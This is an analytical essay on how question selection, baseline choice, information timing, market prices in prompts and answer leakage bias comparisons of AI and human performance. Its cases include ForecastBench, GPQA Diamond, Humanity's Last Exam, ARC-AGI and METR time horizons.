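In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July results, Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench's questions differ from those decision-makers bring to Good Judgment. It takes question topics from decision-makers, and its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks on which there is little data. It also disputes that market questions are a separate type. Two of the institute's own examples can be settled with sports and climate databases: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

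This objection is to the target set, so it would hold even if every score were correct. But Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and its clients' questions are also a selected pool, because they come from people who chose to pay for human judgment, presumably where they expected it to help. Good Judgment says language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no figures.

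Good Judgment also cites the superforecasters' record of beating the market on US Federal Reserve rate decisions, but this evidence fits its argument poorly. In April it had listed European Central Bank interest rates among the data-series subjects on which AI has structural advantages. If people do better than AI on central bank decisions, the distinction between data-rich questions and questions of judgment predicts who forecasts better less well than Good Judgment suggests.

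The Forecasting Research Institute partly addressed this point in its July post, published eight days before Good Judgment's. It agreed that language models may have an advantage on data-series questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar events happen. It considered market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. By then, an AI system ranked first on market questions too. In April, Good Judgment had called market questions the category closest to its clients' work, while noting that some were really data questions.

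The overall market score cannot show how much those disguised questions matter. Researchers could write a rule for identifying them, apply it before looking at the scores, and report scores on the remaining market questions separately. If Cassi AI's system still led on the remaining questions, Good Judgment's objection would be much weaker.

Decision-makers also ask conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that AI did significantly worse on conditional ones when the institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

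### A system that beat the crowd on selected questions

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues showed how much the choice of questions can change the result of comparing an AI system with human forecasters. Their system, built on versions of GPT-4, searched for news articles, produced six forecasts and combined them. The researchers simulated forecasts at up to five dates while each question was open, using only articles from before each date, and compared them with the platforms' crowd forecasts. Over the whole test set, the crowd did clearly better, scoring 0.149 to the system's 0.179 (lower is better).

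People on forecasting platforms choose which questions to forecast and when, so Halawi and colleagues asked how their system would do if it could choose too. On an earlier set of 840 questions, they had found three conditions under which it compared well with the crowd: the crowd was unsure, the forecast date was early, and the search had found many articles. They then applied these conditions to the test set.

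| Condition for including a forecast | System | Crowd | Forecasts left | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% | 56% |
| One of the first three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 84% or 66% | 100% |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 84% | 94% |
| All three | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% | 43% |

(The paper gives both figures for the share of forecasts left by the early dates.)

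Of the three conditions, only the one on the crowd's uncertainty put the system ahead by itself. Using only early dates narrowed the crowd's lead from 0.030 to 0.024, and requiring five articles widened it to 0.033. With all three conditions, the system led by 0.007 on fewer than a quarter of the forecasts. Halawi and colleagues call this lead significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two, and they say their standard errors are probably too small.

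Both sides also did little better on the selected forecasts than a constant 50% would have done. This is almost unavoidable, because the condition on the crowd excludes its confident forecasts, which include its best scores. Even accurate probabilities between 30% and 70% have an average Brier score no better than 0.21.

The published figures imply that, if every forecast counts equally, the system averaged roughly 0.12 on the excluded half, where the crowd was confident, and the crowd averaged about 0.05. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, which hurt its score most when the crowd was rightly almost certain. Keeping only forecasts where the *system* was unsure would instead remove the system's most confident forecasts, and could favour the crowd for the same reason.

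### Filters known in advance and filters found in the results

A user could apply all three of Halawi and colleagues' conditions before the outcome is known, because the crowd's forecast, the date and the number of articles are all available when the user decides whether to consult the system. For someone who plans to use the system only under those conditions, the selected forecasts are a sample of the relevant ones. The system's small lead is therefore relevant evidence for that person, but the selected forecasts are a poor sample for a claim about forecasting in general.

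Such a user must already have a crowd forecast, so they could also average it with the system's. Under all three conditions, the simple average scored 0.237, slightly better than either forecast alone.

Some filters select questions in a way that no user could. For example, nobody can consult an AI only on questions that the crowd will get wrong, so an AI's lead over the crowd on those questions has no practical use, however large.

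A condition that a user could apply may still have done well by luck if researchers chose it by looking at scores. On the earlier 840 questions, Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd by 0.047 when the crowd was unsure, scoring 0.199 against 0.246. On the test questions, its lead under the same condition was only 0.002. A change in the pool may explain part of the drop, since Manifold and Polymarket supplied just under half of the earlier questions and about two thirds of the test questions. The researchers had chosen the conditions using other questions, so luck in the earlier results could not carry over to the test set.

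Searching the results for a lead without testing it on fresh questions can turn up one that is due to chance. Suppose an AI and a crowd are equally good, and an analyst tries 20 unrelated conditions on one set of questions. The chance of finding at least one statistically significant lead for either side at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Picking the best of many entrants carries the same risk. A survey respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Dominus compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had seen, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus also reports that Cassi AI's system beat the price (p = 0.004), and leaves this result uncorrected because the institute had named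 the system beforehand. But the institute had named it for leading the market standings, so the test reused some of the results that had led to its selection. A fresh test would use only market questions that resolved after the July announcement.

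## Test items chosen by who got them right

Test makers often keep or drop an item because of how people or AI systems scored on it. Some want to remove questions with faulty answer keys, and others want a test that is hard for current models. In both cases, the answers used to choose the items are not a fair measure of the people or systems that gave them.

### What selection does to the scores

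Suppose experts have a 70% chance of getting any item right, and two of them each answer 1,000 candidate items. The test maker keeps only the items both got right, about 490 of them, so both experts score 100% on the finished test. A third expert, who took no part in the selection, will get about 70%, because the kept items are no easier than the rest. The first two were lucky on those items and would also score about 70% if they retook the test without remembering it.

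This is regression to the mean. A score chosen for being high usually includes some good luck, which doesn't repeat. An AI with a 70% chance of getting each item right is as good as these experts, but it would appear 30 percentage points worse if researchers compared it with the same expert answers they used to choose the items.

Real items vary in difficulty, so this kind of selection also makes the test easier. Say the experts have a 90% chance on half of the 1,000 items and a 50% chance on the other half, which still averages 70%. Both get about 405 of the easier items and 125 of the harder ones right. A third expert would get about 427 of those 530 right, or 80.6%. In general, if p is an expert's chance on an item and the experts answer independently, both get it right with probability p², so:

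**third expert's accuracy on the kept items = mean(p³) / mean(p²)**

Testing new people removes the effect of luck, just as organisers can remove it by choosing the best bots on separate questions. It does not undo the change in difficulty, so 80.6% would overestimate expert accuracy on all 1,000 candidate items.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics that Rein and colleagues published in November 2023. PhD-level contractors wrote the questions so that a web search would not give the answer. Two other experts in the field then tried each question, as did skilled non-experts with web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Diamond subset as the 198 questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, but the subset could also include questions that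 only one expert got right, if the other had made a clear mistake.

At least four human figures are in circulation:

| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | All of GPQA | 34% |
| Experts who checked the questions | All of GPQA | 65% |
| Experts who checked the questions | Diamond | 81.2% |
| New experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Just under 70% |

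The experts' 65% accuracy rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognised are excluded. Artificial Analysis gives the 65% as expert accuracy on the Diamond questions, but it comes from the full set.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, uses the 81.2% as its human baseline. That figure comes from answers that were also used in selecting the questions. At least one of each Diamond question's two checkers answered it correctly, so the checkers' overall score could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 81.2% implies that both were right on about 62% of the questions and only one on the rest.

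*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a new measurement, for which OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and compared them with its new model o1. The experts scored just under 70%, according to the Nature news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

Regression to the mean would produce a drop like this, because the new experts' luck didn't affect which questions were in the test. But the new experts may also have had less time or less suitable expertise than the original ones, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether they answered only questions in their own field. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

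A blog post, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), assumes that the experts answered questions in all three sciences, and estimates that they got about 55% right outside their own field. The calculation assumes that a third of the questions were in their field and that they got all of those right. However, that 100% score results from selecting questions that experts answered correctly, and new experts would probably score lower. If they got 80% in their own field, the same calculation would give 65% outside it.

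The choice of baseline affected when AI appeared to overtake experts. In September 2024, o1 scored 77.3% with a single attempt at each question, ahead of the new experts but behind the checkers. Stanford HAI therefore credits a later OpenAI model, o3, with being the first to pass the experts, at 87.7% in late 2024. o1's score also varied by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, and OpenAI gave no human scores by subject for comparison.

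Models now score well above both Diamond baselines, so choosing between 70% and 81.2% no longer changes whether models or humans score higher. *GPQA Diamond*, from the testing company Vals AI, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45% as of 1 September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum.

The selection rule may still hide part of the AI's lead, because it excludes many of the questions on which an AI could most clearly beat experts. A question that both checkers got wrong could not enter Diamond, even if its answer key was correct and a model could have solved it.

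### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam instead selected questions that AI models got wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it. Contributors competing for a $500,000 prize pool first tried their questions on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard, and expert reviewers cut these to a public set of 2,500.

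Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 candidate questions and a 10% chance on each of another 500. A human expert has a 50% chance on every question, so the two tie over the whole pool. The test maker keeps only the questions the model got wrong, about 50 from the first group and 450 from the second. On a second try, the model gets about 90 of these 500 right, or 18%, while the human gets 50%, so the selection has turned a tie into a human lead of 32 points.

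Early scores on the real test were very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for o1. The test's makers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and attribute the remaining correct answers to randomness in the models' output and to lucky guesses. Even so, the first version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), presented the low accuracy as showing that the test was effective, and compared it with the same models' much higher scores on older tests. The filter would have produced low scores even if the underlying questions were no harder than those on the older tests, as long as the models sometimes got them wrong.

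The makers also report a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but they did not measure that gap. Their results table lists eight models and no people. The contributors knew the answers to their own questions, but that doesn't show how other experts would do. A usable human baseline would have to come from specialists who had neither written nor reviewed the questions, and it would take a large team of them because the test covers more than a hundred subjects.

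Scores have since risen steeply. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and the best score Stanford HAI gives for 2025 is 38.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Regression to the mean cannot explain a rise that large, but the filter makes the rise larger than it would have been on unfiltered questions. If the hypothetical model improved to 90% on every question, it would gain 40 points on the candidate pool and 72 on the filtered test.

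Such a filter can also distort rankings among models, because it lowers the scores of the models used for filtering the most. When building a science test called FrontierScience, OpenAI discarded some tasks that its own models solved. The company expects the test to be somewhat biased against those models relative to others (*Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks*, 2025).

Selecting questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models solve 60% of the sound ones. The filter passes all 50 faulty questions and 380 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 12%. Expert review should catch some of them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions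 from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical reference answers. They chose text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the 16% may not apply to the whole test. GPQA Diamond's rule tends to exclude wrong keys, because a wrong key would rarely match the answer of an expert working independently.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few solved examples, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the tests, "after selection and validation" every task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, had been solved by at least two members of the public. Between 2 and 10 people had tried each task.

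The makers wanted to show that people could solve every task without special training, and this rule does that. But the resulting 100% is the share of tasks that met the rule, not any person's score. If ten people try a puzzle that 30% of people can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is 85%. A test made entirely of such puzzles would be 100% solvable by this standard, although the average person would score 30%. The standard is also uneven, because a puzzle is more likely to pass when more people try it. If only two people tried the same puzzle, it would have a 9% chance of passing.

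*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports how people did on the candidate puzzles before selection. In total, 407 people made 13,405 attempts, of which 62% succeeded. The makers left many of these puzzles out of the final test. If they mostly dropped the ones that few people solved, average human accuracy on the final test is above 62%, but probably still well below 100%.

For a while, who was ahead depended on which of these two figures was used. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, above 62% but below 100%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An AI at that level almost certainly beats the average person on these puzzles, though it is still short of the constructed 100%.

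Solvability figures for the original ARC tasks have the same weakness. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that 98.8% of the public tasks were solved by at least one of the roughly ten ordinary online participants who tried each task. It notes that this share would probably rise with more participants. A fair comparison with AI would therefore have to use the same standard, for example by counting the tasks that at least one of ten different systems solved.

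### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, object that tests such as Humanity's Last Exam bias the comparison with people by selecting tasks that models struggle with. They propose measuring a model's time horizon instead, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR has skilled people attempt software tasks and records how long they take. The model also tries each task, typically eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a current set of about 230 tasks, some of which have only estimated human times.

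Here the selection affects the human times. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, excluding failed ones. In the 2025 paper, people failed 272 of 558 attempts (49%) on the two sets of longer tasks, and 13 of 249 (5%) on tasks that take at most 30 seconds. An AI's failures, by contrast, do count, lowering its success rate and shortening its time horizon.

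Suppose eight people try a task. Four finish, in 1, 2, 2 and 4 hours, and the geometric mean of their times is 2 hours. The other four give up. If each of them would have needed 8 hours, the geometric mean for all eight would be 4 hours. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks like this has a horizon of 2 hours by METR's rule, but 4 hours if everyone who tried is counted.

METR agrees about the direction of this bias, explaining in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that treating a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would increase the measured task lengths. It left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and Kwa and colleagues add that their payment scheme encouraged some people to give up. If many failures had such causes, counting them all as signs of a longer task would overcorrect. Because people fail far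 more often on long tasks than on very short ones, the bias is probably largest for the strongest models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks.

The choice of human testers can create a larger bias in the opposite direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the current method, says the human times are likely too long for an expert, because the testers know less about the task than a professional who does similar work every day. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on some of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Time horizons may therefore understate AI's ability relative to all the testers while overstating it relative to people who know the code.

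One alternative is to count human failures too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that an AI reaches human level only when it is at least as reliable as people at every task length. A model's horizon is then the length at which its success rate falls below the human rate. The discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows that the result is extremely sensitive to the human data. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. That post concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

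## What each side could look up, and when

Two answers to the same question are a matched pair only if both sides had comparable information when they answered. A forecast made the night before an election will usually beat one made three months earlier, whoever made them. Comparing an AI's late forecast with a person's early one therefore measures timing as well as skill.

### A gap made by timing alone

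Suppose two equally skilled forecasters answer the same question. Both are calibrated, which means that events they call 60% likely happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The first answers early and says 60%. The second answers later, after some news, and says 90%. A calibrated forecaster who states a probability p has an expected Brier score of:

**p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)**

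The early forecaster can expect 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the late one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The late forecaster is therefore ahead by 0.15 without being any more skilled. In ForecastBench's 2024 results, the superforecasters led the best model by only 0.026.

The early forecast was right given the information available at the time. Suppose the news had a 5/8 chance of raising the probability to 90% and a 3/8 chance of lowering it to 10%. The correct forecast beforehand was then 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the late forecaster's expected squared error is 0.09 whichever way the news goes. If the late forecaster knows everything the early one knew, and both use their information fully, the expected gap between their squared errors equals the average squared change in the forecast, which here is 5/8 × 0.3² + 3/8 × 0.5² = 0.15.

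The same effect appears in real market prices. For 3,175 resolved market questions on ForecastBench, Dominus compared the price on the day forecasts were due with the price about ten days earlier. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Ten days of news therefore improved the score by about 0.0076, more than Cassi AI's lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters on market questions in August 2026.

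### The dates that have to agree

Four dates determine what each side could have known.

| Date | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|
| When the people answered | If they answered before the AI, they missed news it could use |
| The AI's retrieval cutoff | A cutoff after the people answered favours the AI, and an earlier one favours the people |
| The model's knowledge cutoff | A model trained after the outcome may know the answer, and one trained long before the question lacks recent news unless it can search |
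| When the crowd made the forecast used as a baseline | An old crowd forecast is easier to beat than a current one |

A model whose knowledge cutoff is well before the day people answered can still be compared fairly with them if it can search for information up to that day.

In 2024, Karger and colleagues produced questions ten days before forecasts were due, so that the superforecasters' nine days and the models' 24 hours would end at the same deadline. The superforecasters worked alone for roughly half their time, then discussed the questions and read one another's reasoning. Karger and colleagues write that people and models faced the same information environment.

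Superforecasters could search the web, while many of the model runs included no recent news, so part of the human lead may have come from reading the news. When Karger and colleagues gave models news articles, the models' forecasts did not improve, but the search method may have been too weak.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that search quality matters a great deal. They built an AI forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater and tested parts of it on the ForecastBench questions that people had answered. The system scored 0.1230 without search, and fixed queries to one search service barely helped, at 0.1217. The score improved to 0.1140 when the system refined its own queries on a better service.

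In August 2025, they also ran the system on prediction-market questions that were still open. On the 64 that had closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market price scored 0.111. So the same system could look level with the crowd or much worse than someone who always answers 50%, depending only on whether it could search. Search probably helps less on most questions, because these markets closed within 11 days of the forecasts and recent news may have nearly settled some of them.

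Open questions have another advantage for testing: no web page can contain their outcomes yet. In a backtest, researchers have to block pages published after the cutoff date, and search engines' date limits often let later pages through. Access to information also matters outside forecasting, for instance when doctors in a medical study can't use their normal reference tools.

Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are essential to how they forecast. The claim that they worked largely alone is overstated, because Karger and colleagues gave them a group stage. The point about updates is fair, since the test had one deadline. But if people could keep updating after that deadline, the AI would have to update on the same days. Otherwise, the people would gain the same kind of advantage as the late forecaster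 in the example.

### Market prices in the prompt

An AI may be given other people's answers to the same question. On ForecastBench's tournament board, the prompt (the text a model receives) for each market question includes the price or crowd forecast from about ten days before the deadline. In the 2024 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 on market questions without this figure and 0.107 with it, so its gap to the superforecasters shrank from 0.059 to 0.033. Its score on data-series questions was 0.138 either way.

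Alur and colleagues separated the effect of the price from the effect of searching. For the runs without a price, they also blocked the largest prediction-market sites.

| Forecast on 76 ForecastBench market questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price | 0.103 |
| The price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |
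| Superforecasters' median | 0.074 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done better in 2024 if it had repeated the price in its prompt. The superforecasters had both search and the price, so the fair comparison in this table is with the model that also had both, and their scores are almost the same. The superforecasters lead the model that had neither by 0.042, but much of that lead is due to what they could look up.

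At least 19 of the 76 questions had apparently not resolved, since only 57 market questions from that round had resolved by August 2026. ForecastBench's 2024 rules scored an unresolved market question by the squared distance between the forecast and the platform's latest crowd forecast. Repeating the crowd forecast does well under that rule, because crowd forecasts often move little. A forecaster whose forecast is better than the crowd's loses points for the difference until the question resolves.

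A year later, some models did little more than repeat the market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Of its 122 forecasts on market questions, 26 matched the price exactly, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of it. A good independent forecaster's predictions would also correlate with an accurate market's prices, so the exact and near matches are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation is.

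GPT-4.5 ranked first among AI models on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues attribute this surprising result to copying the market price. They also found that the best models' scores on these questions were improving by 0.015 a year when models saw the price and by 0.036 a year when they did not. Showing every model the price, which is itself a strong forecast, had hidden much of their progress in forecasting without it.

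### The score for copying the price

Dominus worked out what a ForecastBench entry would score on market questions by submitting the shown price unchanged. The calculation follows the benchmark's own scoring code:

1. For each question, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. An entry that submitted the due-date price every time would average exactly zero.
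2. It adds back the due-date price's average Brier score over the whole pool, which was 0.07694 on 11 August 2026.
3. It converts the result to the Brier Index, on which an entry with the due-date price would score 100 × (1 − √0.07694) = 72.26.
4. The price in the prompt is older and scores 0.00759 worse. An entry that copied it would score 100 × (1 − √0.08453) = 70.93.

| Forecast | Score on market questions |
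|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Shown price, unchanged | 70.93 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%, which scores about 50. With it, they scored far higher, but their changes to the price made it less accurate on average, and repeating it unchanged would have scored almost three points more. ForecastBench ran these models with basic prompts and no search, so a system that reads the news would probably lose fewer points without the price.

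Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93, and 239 scored no higher than 72.26. Entries on the tournament board may use tools, so one that looked up the live price on the due date could score 72.26 without making a forecast of its own. Dominus considers that score unreachable by copying because no participant saw the due-date price, but Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out that models could do better by checking current prices.

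Dominus's best-known figure, that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown, also has a date mismatch. The test behind it uses the adjusted scores from step 1, which compare each forecaster with the newer due-date price, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they actually saw. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters are also compared with the newer price, which is harder to beat, so the test probably understates how much they improved on the price they were shown.

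The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the prices did not give the AI systems an advantage over them. All 90 market questions in the human set included a price, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 of those questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the due-date price. Neither side's score on the market questions shows how well it would forecast an event that no market covers.

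### Accuracy and added information

Whether an AI is as accurate as people is a separate question from whether it adds anything to what people have already published. On accuracy, ForecastBench's overall scores are nearly tied, at 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

An AI that copies a market price is exactly as accurate as the price but useless to anyone who can see it. A less accurate AI can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the market's, because the average of its forecast and the price may be more accurate than either alone.

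To test this, an analyst can mix the AI's forecast with the price. Let A be the AI's Brier score and M the price's. Each one's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, and C is the average of the AI's error multiplied by the price's error. If the mix gives the AI a weight of w, then:

**Brier score of the mix = w²A + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)C**

Giving the AI a small weight improves on the price whenever C is below M. The best-scoring weight is (M − C) / (A + M − 2C), if that lies between 0 and 1. If the AI exactly copies the price, A, M and C are equal, so every mix scores the same as the price.

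Suppose an AI and a market both score 0.10, and C is 0.06. The simple average of their forecasts then scores (0.10 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.06) / 4 = 0.08. An AI that copied the market would also score 0.10, so comparing accuracy alone could not distinguish it from this one.

Alur and colleagues ran such a test on 322 heavily traded market questions about politics, economics and technology. Their system forecast each question on five dates, without being given the price. It scored 0.126, clearly worse than the price's 0.111. A mix of the two, with about one third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, better than either alone. These figures imply a C of about 0.096, below the price's 0.111, as the formula requires.

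The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, so the AI probably did add something. But the evidence is weaker than 1,610 forecasts would suggest, because the five forecasts on each question share one outcome. On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, where the AI was more accurate than the market price, the best mix of the two put most of the weight on the AI and scored no better than the AI alone.

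Dates matter for this test too. If the AI's information is newer than the price, the mix may improve only because it contains later news. A program that only looked up the latest price would appear to add information to a ten-day-old price, though it had just collected a newer human forecast.

Scoring forecasts against the price instead of the outcome cannot answer the second question, because an AI that copied the price would get a perfect score and one that corrected the market's mistakes would lose points. Alur and colleagues scored 1,750 forecasts this way, on markets that were still open, and found that searching brought their system closer to the price. This is reasonable evidence that search helps, since the price is usually a good forecast.

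### The Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. Good Judgment describes the test as a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on the model's knowledge cutoff. The AI was about as accurate as the market. Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, also says that AI systems don't beat the market on rate decisions, "although they're no worse."

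That tie is weak evidence about the AI's own judgment, because the AI was using the market's forecast, and a program that only repeated that forecast would also have done no worse than the market. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the AI reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed as starting points Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities.

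The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the example with two scores of 0.10 shows that equal accuracy does not establish it. Combining the AI's forecasts with market prices from the same days would test it more directly.

There is better evidence that people improved on market forecasts. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures on Fed decisions in 2024–2025. The superforecasters could see the futures prices, so they apparently added information beyond those prices. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that they also beat Polymarket on 25 central bank decisions, though here the company was judging its own product.

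Good Judgment also describes two occasions when its forecasters held firm. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved towards no further rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, which proved right. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% before rising again. The company chose these examples knowing the outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than a record of every decision.

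The September forecast also gained very little. If the market was at 92%, moving to 100% improved the Brier score by 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, the same move would have worsened the score by 0.1536. The move therefore improved the expected score only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%, and we can't tell from one correct outcome whether it was.

Many Fed decisions leave even less room to beat the market. Before the January 2026 meeting, traders on Kalshi put the chance of no rate change at 99%, according to Fortune (2026). If that price was calibrated, its expected Brier score was only 0.0099. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the backtest could have covered only about 14 decisions. The few surprises among them probably determined most of the differences between the three sides.

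Good Judgment goes further and argues that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot resist a market overreaction, because it moves with the market. That is true of a system that only copies the market price, but AI forecasters don't have to work that way. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.085 on ForecastBench's market questions with the largest prediction-market sites blocked, against 0.096 for the market price (lower is better). It may have picked up some market odds from news articles, but it could not have beaten the price just by repeating it.

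## Answers that leak into the test

Researchers often test AI systems on questions with known answers because they can score the results at once. In a backtest of a forecasting system, the questions have already resolved, and the system is allowed to use only information from before the outcome. If the answer reaches the system anyway, a good score may reflect memory or a search that happened to find the answer instead of skill.

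Comparing AI and humans only on items both answered can increase the risk that the answers have leaked to the model. Items that people have already answered, such as questions on forecasting platforms or published medical cases, tend to be older and public, so their answers are more likely to have leaked than those of other items in the target set. Using only recent items reduces this risk but changes the mix of items, because forecasting questions that opened and resolved recently are mostly short-term.

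### How many leaks reverse a result

Suppose an AI's true Brier score is 0.12 and the humans score 0.10, so the humans are better. A share L of the questions leaks, and the AI scores 0 on those. If the leaked questions are otherwise typical, then:

**recorded score = (1 − L) × true score**

The AI appears to beat the humans once (1 − L) × 0.12 falls below 0.10, which happens when more than a sixth of the questions leak. The threshold is lower if the leaked questions are ones the AI would have done badly on, and higher if the leaks give only hints.

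| AI's score on the leaked questions without the leak | With the leak | Share of leaks that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 8% |

Now suppose that 5% of the target set has leaked, but 20% of the questions that people answered have leaked. An AI that scores 0 on leaked questions and 0.12 on the rest would score 0.114 on the whole target set and 0.096 on the shared questions. Because lower scores are better, it would beat the humans' 0.10 on the shared questions, but only because a higher proportion of those had leaked.

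Human forecasters can also know the answer before they forecast. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, a user of the betting site Manifold writes that people very often bet on events that have already happened. If researchers take the crowd's forecast after the outcome is public but before the site closes the question, the comparison is biased in favour of the humans.

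### How answers get in

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways that answers can reach a system in a backtest. The choice of questions alone can reveal an answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a system that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then.

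Halawi and colleagues' 2024 dataset included the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" It had resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024. The crowd forecast before the outcomes, so it didn't have this clue. But if the 3.8% also holds for Halawi and colleagues' test set, a perfect score on those questions would have improved their system's average by only about 0.007, while the system trailed the crowd by 0.030.

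Questions written from later news stories can also reveal their answers, because the news mostly reports things that happened. In a dataset by Dai and colleagues, one question asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that unless it had happened.

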